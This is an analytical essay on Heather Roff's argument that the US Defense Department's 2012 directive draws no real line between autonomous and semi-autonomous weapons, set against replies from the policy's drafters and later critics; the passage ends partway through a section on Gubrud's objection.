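# Heather Roff on the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in US policy

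## What the 2012 directive calls autonomous and semi-autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09, is the department's policy on weapons that can carry out some of their functions without a person. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed it on 21 November 2012. The campaign group Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* says no country had previously announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons. The directive divides weapons into two main classes, autonomous and semi-autonomous, and the class largely determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets before the department builds and fields it. Outside a few listed uses, three of the department's top officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon rarely needs their approval.

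Heather Roff is a political scientist and ethicist of war who taught at the University of Denver from 2013 to 2015. In *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?*, a January 2015 article for the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, she argued that there is no real difference between the directive's autonomous and semi-autonomous classes, because the US Department of Defense had not settled when a human has selected a target or who counts as the operator. If almost any guided weapon can pass as semi-autonomous, senior officials will review very few of them. People who helped to write the policy reply that a human's choice of target is a real test that armed forces already know how to apply.

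Much of the argument depends on a few lines in the directive's glossary. The wording Roff read stayed in force until the Department of Defense reissued the directive in January 2023, apart from some changes in May 2017 that the department described as administrative.

### The definitions

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Only these two functions, selecting and engaging, determine whether a weapon is autonomous. The glossary defines target selection as the "determination" that a particular target, or a specific group of targets, "is to be engaged". It has no entry for engagement, which means the use of force against the selected target. A missile that plots its own course around obstacles is not autonomous for that reason alone, since a person may still have chosen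 its target.

The sophistication of the software does not matter either. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the US delegation to the United Nations talks on these weapons explained that the department had developed its definitions after considering existing weapons, and that they rest on what people rely on a weapon to do. Quite simple machines can therefore qualify as autonomous. Gregory Allen, then at the Washington think tank CSIS, gave the example of the Israeli Harpy in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). The Harpy is a decades-old drone that circles over a region for up to nine hours. When it detects emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, it homes in on the source and attacks, without anyone having picked out that particular radar.

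A human-supervised autonomous weapon lets its operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. It still counts as autonomous because it can fire without further action from them. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States said it had intended its definition of an autonomous weapon to describe systems such as Aegis and Phalanx, which defend ships against incoming missiles. By the department's wording, the United States had therefore been using autonomous weapons for decades before it had a policy on them.

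The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "is intended to only engage" what a human operator has selected, whether single targets or "specific target groups". Its glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a weapon system", which is close to circular. The directive elsewhere names "commanders and operators" side by side but gives no rule for telling them apart. The term "specific target group" had no definition until 2023.

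The two main definitions also use different tests. A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, and as semi-autonomous because of what people intend it to do, so a single missile could in principle meet both.

The glossary then lists functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform by itself. The weapon may acquire potential targets (detect them with its sensors), track and identify them, and cue them to an operator, which means bringing them to the operator's attention. Once a person has selected targets, the weapon may prioritize them, time the shot, and provide terminal guidance, steering the munition through the last part of its flight. The list is open-ended ("including, but not limited to"). The only condition is that a human keeps control over the decision to select individual targets and specific target groups.

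That condition is very important. The physicist Mark Gubrud, a critic of the policy, observed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that semi-autonomous weapons may have every technical capability of autonomous weapons except target selection, and that the directive contains very little on what selection consists of. Gubrud (2015) read the directive as allowing a person to make the selection before the weapon starts to search.

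### Fire-and-forget munitions

Munitions that find their target only after launch are hard to classify. Some fire-and-forget weapons, which nobody can recall or redirect in flight, lock on to the target before they leave the aircraft or ship. Others lock on afterwards, because the seeker, the sensor that guides the munition, cannot detect the target from the launch point. No person is involved when one of these weapons detects something, so from the outside it looks much like a weapon selecting its own target.

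The department nevertheless explicitly classed such munitions as semi-autonomous, provided that their users rely on suitable tactics, techniques and procedures, the military's term for its standard ways of operating. These must "maximize the probability" that when the seeker switches on, the only targets inside its "acquisition basket", the area it can sense, are those an operator has already selected.

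Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the directive, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz explained the practice a month after Roff's article, in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). Their main example is a fight between aircraft beyond visual range. A computer presents potential targets, typically from radar, and the pilot weighs their altitude, speed and identification signals against the general situation before deciding whether to attack a particular aircraft or group. If the missile locks on after launch, it leaves with no data on the particular aircraft. It flies to a point in space, activates its seeker and searches for anything that fits its parameters. The missile attacks what the pilot chose only because the pilot has set up the shot so that nothing else should be in the seeker's view.

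Homing weapons date back to the Second World War. A German submarine crew would find a ship and fire the Wren torpedo at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres before its underwater microphones began to steer it towards the noise of the propeller. Scharre and Horowitz contrast this with loitering munitions such as the Harpy, or the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile that the United States held in the 1980s. Crews launch a loitering munition into a general area to hunt for a class of target, without knowing which radar or ship it will hit. Both kinds of weapon home in unaided at the end, but they differ in how widely they search and how much the person knew about the target at launch.

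The clause gives no figure for the probability and sets no limit on how far or how long a seeker may search. If a merchant ship strayed into the basket and the missile struck it, nothing in the clause would make the missile autonomous. The strike would be an "unintended engagement", damage to people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack, which is the kind of accident the department wrote the directive to reduce. So the hardware alone cannot settle the label. Scharre and Horowitz accept this and advise looking at the doctrine and procedures for a weapon's use as well as its technical specifications. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still gives fire-and-forget missiles as its example of semi-autonomous weapons.

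### What each label permits

The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to use lethal force and has no rule against using them on people. They go through the department's ordinary acquisition process. For weapons on unmanned platforms such as drones, designers must also ensure that the weapon does not select and engage new targets by itself if communications fail or degrade. It may still attack a target that an authorised operator had selected beforehand.

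The ordinary route still requires substantial checking. Both classes must undergo realistic testing and a legal review, and both need controls that trained operators can readily understand. Designers of both must also leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), another paper for the UN talks, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term and explained that the department deliberately chose to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" about targeting.

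Supervised autonomous weapons may skip senior review only for local defence against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. They may protect manned installations from a fixed position, or manned platforms such as ships and vehicles from on board, and they may not select humans as targets. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defences, including the American Patriot system. They conceded that the supervisor may be too slow to prevent a given mistaken shot, but could still stop the next ones. Scharre (2023) noted in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2012 rules required senior approval before the department could put a supervised weapon of this kind on an uncrewed vehicle.

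A third exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Some forms of electronic attack, such as jamming, fall under it.

Any use outside these three policies requires senior review. This includes a missile that searches for and destroys tanks on its own, and any autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, supervised or not. The rule formally covers semi-autonomous weapons too, but their exemption is so broad that few would need review, apart from designs that break the rule on lost communications. In 2012 the reviewers were the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. All three had to approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders had to get specific approval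 before using or modifying an approved weapon in a way that took it outside the exemptions.

Before development, the three officials had to satisfy themselves on five points:

- the design allows for appropriate human judgment;
- the weapon can finish an engagement in the time its commanders intend, or else break off or wait for further human input;
- its safeguards address failures and loss of control;
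- there are plans for testing it under realistic conditions;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The 2012 directive set six requirements that a weapon had to meet before fielding. Most called for evidence that the plans had worked, and the list also included adequate training and a final legal review.

The same three officials could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive much of this "in cases of urgent military operational need", a phrase the department left undefined. Only the legal review had to go ahead regardless. Human Rights Watch called the provision a loophole within a loophole, and took it to mean that a weapon could proceed without some of the tests and design safeguards. Scharre, commenting on the version the department kept in 2023, read it more broadly, as an escape clause from the whole approval process. The 2012 wording allows either reading, because the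 waiver applies to a section that opens with the duty to obtain the three approvals, but that duty also appears in the main policy text, which the waiver clause does not mention.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people have thought it does. Human Rights Watch described it as "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, with waivers. It treated the clause on non-lethal force as the general rule for such weapons and the senior review as an exception. The clause is better read as part of a list of uses that don't need the review. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, made a similar mistake in February 2021 when he said that existing policy required a human somewhere in the decision to fire. Allen replied in his CSIS article that Pelini was "simply wrong" and that the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the department's policy.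 The official position had been public since at least April 2015, when Michael Meier told a UN meeting in Geneva, in the *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review (Breaking Defense, 2023), and Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had even attempted it. He took this as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the process is. Breaking Defense saw two other possible explanations. Either no proposed weapon had been both lethal and autonomous enough to need the review, or some had and the department had waived it.

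## Roff's argument that the distinction makes no difference

Roff first criticized the directive on different grounds, when she wrote about it for the Huffington Post in 2013. She welcomed it as a first step because it made clear who was responsible for testing, training and doctrine, but she objected to the senior review. She considered it a legal loophole that let the three reviewing officials set aside the directive's safeguards whenever they agreed. The decision would not reach the Secretary of Defense or the president. Roff thought this eroded "proper authority", the requirement in just war theory that only a legitimate authority may take a country to war.

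The text does not give the three officials that power. The Department of Defense requires them to "ensure" that a weapon meets a list of criteria before they approve it. These criteria largely repeat the safeguards that apply to every weapon under the policy, so the review is an extra check. The officials would still need a waiver from the Deputy Secretary to bypass the criteria. Roff was right that the directive gives neither the Secretary nor the president a part in the approval. But "proper authority" concerns the decision to go to war, not the approval of a missile for production. The criticism still holds in that the officials judge for themselves whether a design is "appropriate" or its safeguards "sufficient".

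She still held this view in January 2015, when she spoke at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI and other powerful technologies. In her slides, titled *Law, Ethics, & Autonomous Weapons Systems* and signed Roff Perkins, she called the policy "easily overridden". She also listed command responsibility (a commander's liability for what subordinates do) and the definitions of "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" as problems.

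The article Roff wrote after the conference drops the override and takes up the other two. Duck of Minerva published it on 12 January and the Huffington Post on 16 January, according to the bibliography of *The Ethical Autonomy Project* at CNAS, the Washington think tank that published Scharre and Horowitz's paper. The change of target makes her criticism more serious, because in 2013 she feared that three officials would approve autonomous weapons too readily, while in 2015 she worried that the weapons might never come before those officials for approval.

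### Four functions

Roff began the Duck of Minerva article by describing what she thought people mean in practice by "semi" and "fully" autonomous. She wrote that a weapon system has roughly four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A semi-autonomous weapon performs at least one of them autonomously and perhaps three, which implies that a fully autonomous weapon performs all four.

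Her first example was the Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun that guards a perimeter and finds intruders by heat and motion. The second was precision-guided munitions, which fly to coordinates or to a spot that someone marks with a laser. She then turned to three fire-and-forget weapons: the Harpy, the American Maverick anti-tank missile and the Israeli Opher guided bomb. This is how she sorted them:

| Weapon | Mobility | Navigation | Targeting | Trigger |
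|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung SGR-1 | no | no | yes | no |
| Precision-guided munitions | yes | in some cases | no | yes |
| Harpy, Maverick, Opher | yes | yes | to some extent | yes |

"Targeting" changes its meaning from row to row. The sentry gun does its own targeting in the sense that it detects a person, but for a guided bomb, targeting means choosing what to hit, which a person does. The fire-and-forget weapons detect targets but only arguably choose them, so their entry is "to some extent". The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to detect and identify targets by itself, so the sentry gun's one autonomous function would not stop it from qualifying as semi-autonomous. Defenders of the policy object to counting functions at all, since the directive's distinction depends only on selection and engagement.

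The weapons in the last row matter most for her argument. They run on software that she called relatively "stupid," which compares what the sensors pick up with a stored representation. She wrote that they count as semi-autonomous because a human had at some point pre-selected the target, which might be a hostile radar emitter or the infrared image of a particular tank. Unlike a particular tank, which is a single object that somebody has looked at, "hostile radar emitter" is a description, and whoever launches a Harpy may not know whether anything in the area fits it.

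Seven years later, Allen used the same Harpy as a clear example of an autonomous weapon under the same definitions. His reading fits the wording better, because nobody has selected an individual radar or a specific group of radars. Still, the wording seems unclear if a specialist could classify one of the best-known weapons in the debate as semi-autonomous.

### Does choosing the training data count as selecting the target?

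The first of Roff's two worries about where the technology was going was legal. A military object is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and attacking it would bring a direct military advantage. Roff wrote that nothing in the weapons of the time accounted for these conditions. This point is in tension with her title, because it implies that what the human selects does matter. A pilot who picks out one tank can ask whether destroying it would bring any advantage, but someone who has specified only a type of tank can't.

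Her second worry was weapons that target people. Facial recognition already worked well and AI systems were learning quickly, so she expected armed forces to want both. She predicted that the next "semi-autonomous" weapons would combine facial and image recognition with infrared and radar sensors, move and navigate by themselves, and learn while deployed. They would operate in the air, at sea and possibly on land.

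Such weapons might be unable to check with a human before firing because there is no time, too little bandwidth, a security risk in transmitting, or too few staff for the number of weapons. Would the software have to be 50, 80 or 99 per cent accurate before it was allowed to fire? How could anyone verify that a learning system was still following its programming, if it might learn that the programming was hindering its mission?

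She then asked whether a weapon like this would still be semi-autonomous. She compared it to weapons that armed forces already use, which find and strike targets by themselves using criteria a person set beforehand. Armed forces call these weapons semi-autonomous because of that earlier human choice. A system that learns what to recognise from a training data set also depends on an earlier human choice, since somebody picked the examples in it. If setting the criteria counts as selecting the target, picking the examples might count too. Common sense would say that it doesn't, Roff wrote, but "so far militaries may say 'yes.'"

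The 2012 wording gives some grounds for denying that someone who trains a weapon's software to recognise targets thereby selects them, since selecting a target means determining that it "is to be engaged". Suppose an engineer labels thousands of photographs of tanks, and three years later a missile using the resulting software destroys a tank that did not exist at the time of the labelling. The engineer decided what the software would recognise as a tank, but it would be very strange to say that the engineer determined that this tank was to be attacked.

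The analogy is more damaging when extended to an officer who launches the same missile with orders to destroy the enemy's tanks in some valley. The department could call those tanks a "specific target group", a term it had not defined. The officer would then have selected the targets, and the training data would only be the means of finding them. A military that wanted the "semi-autonomous" label would therefore not need Roff's strained reading, in which the programmer selects the targets.

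She also treated two kinds of learning as one. A system can learn from examples in a laboratory and stay fixed afterwards, or it can keep learning in the field. Her question about training data concerns learning in the laboratory, but the weapon she predicted would also learn in the field. There its criteria may drift away from anything a person chose, which makes it much harder to say that a human made the selection, and a year later she made this her test.

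### Who is the operator?

A semi-autonomous weapon engages targets that a human *operator* has selected, so the label also depends on who counts as the operator. The directive, Roff said, "does not define, much to my dismay, 'operator.'" She suggested it could be the programmer with the training data, the airman under orders to push the button, or the commander who gave the order.

This is wrong, since the glossary has an entry for the word. Her mistake makes little difference to the argument, because the entry is circular and readers cannot tell from it which of the three people is meant.

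Other passages narrow down who the operator could be. The Department of Defense wants controls that "trained operators" can understand and use to switch functions on and off. It also tells the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in doctrine and the rules of engagement. These operators use the weapon in the field, which all but rules out the programmer. It is less clear whether the commander counts as an operator. One paragraph puts a duty of care on "persons who authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" the weapons, and a commander who orders an attack seems to direct their use rather than operate them.

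Taken literally, this means that if a commander picks the target and an airman only fires, no operator has selected a target, and an ordinary guided missile absurdly falls outside the definition of semi-autonomous. In practice, everyone counts the commander's choice, so people must already be reading "operator" more loosely than the text suggests, and the directive doesn't specify how loosely the word can be read. Roff's question is therefore a good one, even though her programmer is an unlikely answer.

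She added that separating commanders from operators makes command responsibility more of a problem. The paragraph on the duty of care partly addresses this problem, since it binds those who authorise and direct an attack as well as those who carry it out. The definition has hardly changed since. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revised directive drops the word "human" before "operator" and defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system".

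### From unclear terms to a free choice of label

Roff concluded that the line between the two classes is a distinction without difference, and that "taken to the extreme" militaries would only need to claim that a weapon is semi-autonomous. The qualification is important because vague terms produce doubtful cases without eliminating the clear ones. A pilot who locks a missile on to one aircraft has selected a target under any reading. Her argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. In doubtful cases, the wording does not settle which label is correct, so whoever applies it has a good deal of freedom. This freedom matters a great deal because the semi-autonomous class mostly escapes senior review.

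Three months later, Gubrud took up Roff's phrase and raised the same doubt in more practical terms. He asked whether selection means that a commander makes a decision, that an operator sends commands to the weapon, or that the machine announces some targets and gets a "Go". He wanted to abandon the question and count any system that operates without further human intervention as autonomous, including homing missiles that have been in service for decades. He argued that if such a system does what its users intended, this only shows that it has not malfunctioned yet.

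### Weapons already in service

Roff also stated in the article that "presently there are no autonomous weapons systems fielded". This was false by the directive's definitions, which count supervised ship defences such as Aegis and Phalanx as autonomous. Phalanx also meets Roff's own definition, a weapon capable of targeting and firing without intervention by a human operator. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey of existing weapons, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), gives whole sections to air defences and to active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle.

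The error counts against Roff's conclusion to some extent. If the department had wanted to keep the autonomous class empty, it would hardly have put its own ship defences there. But calling them autonomous had no consequences for the department, because the directive exempts these defences from senior review anyway. Roff's suspicion would have to be tested on offensive weapons, for which the label decides whether the review happens.

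Her statement is now out of date. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that about two years earlier, a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers in a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. According to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, AI identified the targets within an area that people had selected: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

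### The 2016 test: learning in the field

The following winter, Roff debated a ban on autonomous weapons in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with Paulo Santos and Monika Chansoria, who both preferred regulation. In December, Roff (2015) insisted in *Autonomous weapons* that such weapons are not just smarter smart bombs. A human sets the location a guided bomb flies to, however precise the bomb is, whereas an autonomous weapon would choose its own target. "The very choice of target is the issue", she wrote. This is very close to the principle behind the directive's two classes. She evidently still thought a distinction could be drawn, but objected to how the department had drawn it.

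In February, Roff (2016) tried to draw the distinction herself in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, by considering what "select" could mean. It might mean sensing a target, but then cruise missiles, torpedoes and sea mines would all be autonomous, and no state would accept that. It might mean scanning an area for a particular input, such as a radar signature or a face. She argued that such a weapon is automatic, because it is searching for a target that a human has already selected by programming its parameters or by identifying an object or an area. In her view, a weapon selects a target only when it chooses among a range of objects or persons in pursuit of a military objective, much as soldiers work out how to take a hill.

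From this she derived two classes. "Sophisticated automatic weapons" may move and navigate by themselves, but they cannot learn or change their goals. "Limited learning" weapons can learn while deployed and change their sub-goals, the intermediate aims that lead to an assigned objective. She argued that states should regulate where and how they use the first class and ban the second. Her reasons were the danger to civilians, the risk of escalation, an arms race in AI, and the sensor networks that such weapons would need across battlefields and cities. Roff (2015), in *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality*, had already argued that one state's use of autonomous weapons would probably start an arms race. She responded to claims that a ban was impractical by arguing that states had banned blinding lasers before anyone used them, and that some militaries could already build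 limited learning into weapons but were holding back.

The new line rests on a different principle from the directive's, and in one respect it abandons a position Roff held a year earlier. In January 2015 she thought it contrary to common sense that choosing the training data could amount to selecting the targets. By February 2016, programming the target parameters was enough to count as selecting them. On this view, a system that learned from photographs in a laboratory and no longer changes would seem to be automatic, and a human would have selected its targets. She could have answered that hand-written criteria are open to inspection and learned ones often aren't, but she did not make that the test.

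Roff's distinction is also more lenient than the department's in some cases. She would class the Harpy as automatic, needing only regulation, because it searches for a programmed signature. On Allen's reading, the directive classes it as autonomous and requires senior review. The Bakhmut drones would probably also be automatic under Roff's test, since people had identified the area, unless the drones were learning in flight. Even a drone that searches a city for one man's face would fall outside the ban. Roff thought militaries were unlikely to use automatic weapons against people, because such weapons cannot weigh necessity, precaution and proportionality, but her test does not prevent that use.

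Elsewhere she is stricter, and her ban might cover some weapons that the directive would class as semi-autonomous. One example is a missile that learns in flight how to evade a fleet's defences but is allowed to strike only the ship an officer chose. It might fall under the ban because it learns and revises its sub-goals, but Roff also says that the banned weapons choose their targets, and she doesn't explain what happens when a weapon has one feature without the other. The ban would also be hard to verify. Nobody can see from the outside whether a weapon's software changes in flight or only between missions, so a government could claim that its weapon doesn't learn just as easily as it could claim that a human selected the target.

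Roff was also wrong to believe that no state would call defences against rockets and mortars autonomous, given how the directive treats supervised defences. Conn (2016), in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*, reports that diplomats at the UN talks repeatedly cited the American counter-rocket system and the Harpy as weapons in service that appeared to be autonomous.

### A matter of degree

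Roff was tired of hearing the same few examples, so she compiled a database of 284 weapon systems in service, made by leading manufacturers in Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. She coded each for about 20 capabilities and combined these into three indices: self-mobility, self-direction (related to identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Conn reports that most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, while few if any had self-determination capabilities. The ban Roff proposed that February would therefore have affected almost none of the weapons then in service. She expected this to change because militaries wanted systems that could adapt and take on vaguer tasks.

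She was still asking about the directive's definition, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" The question matters outside the United States too. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, a US Air Force journal article that cites her criticism, says that, of all state definitions, the directive's is the one others borrow most often, and names the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as one borrower.

By late 2016 Roff also objected to yes-or-no classifications. Autonomy "isn't just binary", she said in an interview published by HuffPost as *Experts Weigh In On Autonomous Weapons*. She proposed considering how broad the weapon's task is, how much the human knows and controls before launch, and how much time and distance separate the decision from the use of force. She still set a firm limit at weapons that go from attack to attack without checking back. Fielding one, she argued, hands the commander's legal duty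 to weigh civilian harm to a machine, which she considered both unlawful and immoral.

Roff later advised the Defense Innovation Board on the AI ethics principles that the department adopted in 2020. She wrote *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a week after a 2024 conference in Vienna on regulating these weapons. In it, she argued that human control over weapons had always meant rules and processes, because nobody physically controls an arrow or a missile after release. She described autonomy as a behaviour and judged the weapon system as a whole. Her example was a combat aircraft that flies to set coordinates, assesses threats, picks a munition, fires an air-to-air missile and returns. The autonomous weapon in this example is the entire system, including its sensors and communications, and the missile is only one part.

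She wrote that such an aircraft "could be completely permissible". That is hard to reconcile with the ban she wanted in 2016, unless the aircraft does no learning in flight. She does not discuss the 2023 revision or the semi-autonomous class in the essay. She now sees the difficult question as how much of their authority commanders may delegate, and to whom or what.

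## The case for keeping the distinction

Scharre had defended the directive's two classes before Roff's article appeared. His 2014 essay, *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, lists the tasks that go into an attack, including acquiring and tracking potential targets, aiming, timing, homing and detonation. Machines had been doing many of these for decades. He argued that only one task, choosing the specific targets to attack, should determine how a weapon is classified.

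He made the same point to diplomats in Geneva in April 2015, in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. He drew a comparison with a self-driving car, which brakes, changes lanes and perhaps picks the route, while a person presumably still chooses the destination.

If Scharre is right, a weapon's autonomy depends on whether the weapon or a person chooses the target, not on how many of Roff's four functions it performs. A missile can steer, search and detonate by itself and still be semi-autonomous if a person chose its target. A gun fixed to a border post has no mobility or navigation, so under Roff's scheme it could never be fully autonomous, even if it selected and shot people without human approval. Scharre would call that gun autonomous, and it would also count as autonomous under the directive.

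This refutes the four-function account but does not answer Roff's harder question of what a person must do to count as having chosen the target.

### Three meanings of autonomy

Scharre and Horowitz took up that question in their February 2015 paper. They do not mention Roff. On this point they cite Gubrud, the *New York Times* reporter John Markoff and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, among others, so the paper is best read as part of an argument that began before Roff joined it.

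Scharre and Horowitz begin by separating three things that people mean by "autonomy":

- the relationship between person and machine: whether the machine stops and waits for a person, runs while a person watches and can intervene, or runs with nobody able to intervene;
- the complexity of the machine, from a trip wire to a robot that teaches itself to walk;
- the task that the machine performs.

A machine's complexity, the human role in its operation, and the task it performs vary independently. A toaster and a landmine are both very simple, and both finish their work without a person, but they do very different things. Calling a machine autonomous is therefore meaningless, they argue, without naming the task.

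A weapon can therefore also become much more sophisticated without changing class. A missile might use automatic target recognition to ensure it hits the tank an officer chose, and it would still be semi-autonomous. Roff had expected that weapons able to learn would make the label untenable. On this account, learning makes a weapon more complex but affects its classification only if the weapon also takes over the choice of target.

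### The reworded definitions

Scharre and Horowitz thought the official definitions were clear enough, but offered sharper ones because some critics had interpreted the official wording differently. They define an autonomous weapon as one "intended to select and engage targets where a human has not decided" that those specific targets are to be engaged. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups "that a human has decided are to be engaged".

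The new wording fixes two faults in the old. One is that the old wording defined one class by what a weapon can do and the other by what people intend, so a weapon could fall into both. The American sensor fuzed weapon is an example. A pilot releases it over a group of enemy vehicles, and it scatters small submunitions with infrared sensors, each of which fires a charge at any hot vehicle it detects below. The pilot does not choose which submunition hits which vehicle. Scharre classed the weapon as semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the group, but he accepted that it would be selecting its own targets if a pilot launched it blindly into an area. It can therefore do what the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon describes. The new wording removes this contradiction by including intention in both definitions.

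The other fix addresses Roff's question about the operator. The reworded definition depends only on whether "a human" decided, so a commander's choice plainly counts. The new wording also makes the programmer even less likely to count as the human who decided.

The drawback of the rewording is that the class depends still more on what people have in mind. Scharre had written in 2014 that the key difference lay in a weapon's intended use and in the decision "in the mind of the human operator" at launch. That is a reasonable account of choosing a target, but an outsider can't easily check it. The Department of Defense did not adopt the rewording in 2023, and Scharre (2023) noted that it left the core of both definitions unchanged.

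### The homing torpedo

Scharre and Horowitz's best-known argument concerns the Wren, the wartime homing torpedo. Some critics said that a munition with a seeker "selects" whatever the seeker finds. Scharre and Horowitz replied that, if so, autonomous weapons had existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the whole debate was "a lot of fuss for nothing". People who worry about autonomous weapons are mostly worried about something that does not exist yet, so a definition that covers most of the guided weapons of the past seventy years probably misses what worries them.

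As an argument about definitions, this is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that autonomous weapons must be new. Scharre and Horowitz do not apply that assumption consistently. Their definition includes supervised defences already in service, which they call a notable exception. Weapons may also have been autonomous for a long time before people began to object.

Their account of how crews used the Wren is more persuasive. No submarine captain fired one of these torpedoes into the open ocean hoping a ship would turn up, because that would have wasted it.

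The same holds for modern homing missiles, and the paper gives figures. The American HARM, a missile that homes in on radars, has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, which also attacks radars, can cover 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. A crew that fired a HARM without knowing of a radar would almost certainly waste it, so they have to choose a target first.

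This seems to me the best argument for the distinction, because it rests on the missile's short flight, which forces the crew to choose, rather than on anyone's stated intentions. But the argument weakens as missiles fly further and search for longer, and the paper gives no figure for when a homing missile becomes a hunting one. Four and a half minutes is easy to tell from 2.7 hours, but a missile that searched for half an hour would be harder to classify.

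### Which class the Harpy belongs to

Roff wrote in Duck of Minerva that the Harpy, the Maverick and the Opher "are still considered" semi-autonomous, without saying by whom. But Scharre, who had led the drafting of the directive, had already described the Harpy in 2014 as one of at least two lethal weapons that select and engage targets on their own. His paper with Horowitz describes the Harpy as fully autonomous and as an isolated exception, along with the PMK-2, a sea mine in Russian and Chinese service that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes.

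Their reason is that nobody has picked out a particular radar, which also favours Allen's reading. Scharre granted that the Harpy's seeker may work the same way as the one in an ordinary anti-radar missile.

Later writers mostly agree with him. Watts (2023), on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, described the Harpy as widely considered an autonomous weapon. Sari (2026) lists it among systems similar to the Phalanx. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) more cautiously calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. These classifications come from commentators, not the department, but I have found no comparable support for Roff's classification.

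Roff's mistake weakens her argument. She used the Harpy and the Maverick together to show that a vague "pre-selection" by a human was enough for a weapon to count as semi-autonomous. But if the Harpy is autonomous and the Maverick is not, the directive does distinguish a weapon sent to look for any hostile radar from one fired at a particular tank.

### Horowitz on what the policy requires

Horowitz later worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complained that officials and commentators kept citing requirements the directive does not contain. He wrote that it does not ban autonomous weapons or regulate research, prototyping or experiments. He also wrote that it does not require a human in the loop, as Allen had also pointed out. It does require "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which he explained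 as an informed human decision before the use of force. He described the senior review as a simple checklist drawn from rules that already apply to all weapons.

His first example is the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, including recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Its crew normally controls it directly, but if more threats arrive than people can track, an operator switches it to automatic. The commander who authorised its use and the operator who turned on the automatic mode both exercised human judgment, even though neither picks the individual missiles.

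Horowitz then imagines an air-to-air missile for a battle without communications. A commander has authorised force and an operator launches the missile, which switches on its seeker, uses computer vision to find a target and destroys it. Nobody can call the missile back after launch. Horowitz sees the same kind of human decision here as with radar-guided missiles already in service, and says the only difference is a smarter seeker.

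He never says which class this missile falls into. Under the definitions he and Scharre proposed in 2015, that depends on whether someone had chosen a particular aircraft or group before the launch, which the example doesn't specify. The commander's authorisation doesn't determine the class, because a commander authorises a Harpy too. So this is a good defence of the policy as a whole, but it does little to help tell the two classes apart.

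If the senior review only rechecks requirements that every weapon must already meet, it matters less when a weapon avoids the review through a generous label. Horowitz does see some value in the review, because it prompts senior leaders to take an extra look at weapons that might raise concerns and can give troops more confidence in them. A mislabelled weapon would not get that extra look.

In a 2026 interview, Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz went further and said that separate Pentagon guidance and the law of war, not the directive, keep humans involved in battlefield decisions. He still classed fire-and-forget missiles that home in on radars as semi-autonomous, while pointing out that no human supervises one after launch and that the radar might be on the roof of a school. He worried that people who try to say what AI should not do in weapons will end up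 condemning missiles that most of them accept.

### Gubrud's objection

Gubrud had been attacking the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons since 2013, when he called it "fuzzy and broken" in *US killer robot policy*, an article on the website of ICRAC, a group that campaigns for arms control on robots. Gubrud (2015) took up Roff's phrase and also answered Scharre and Horowitz's new wording, which he said they had produced after a series of exchanges with him. He thought the new wording clarified very little.

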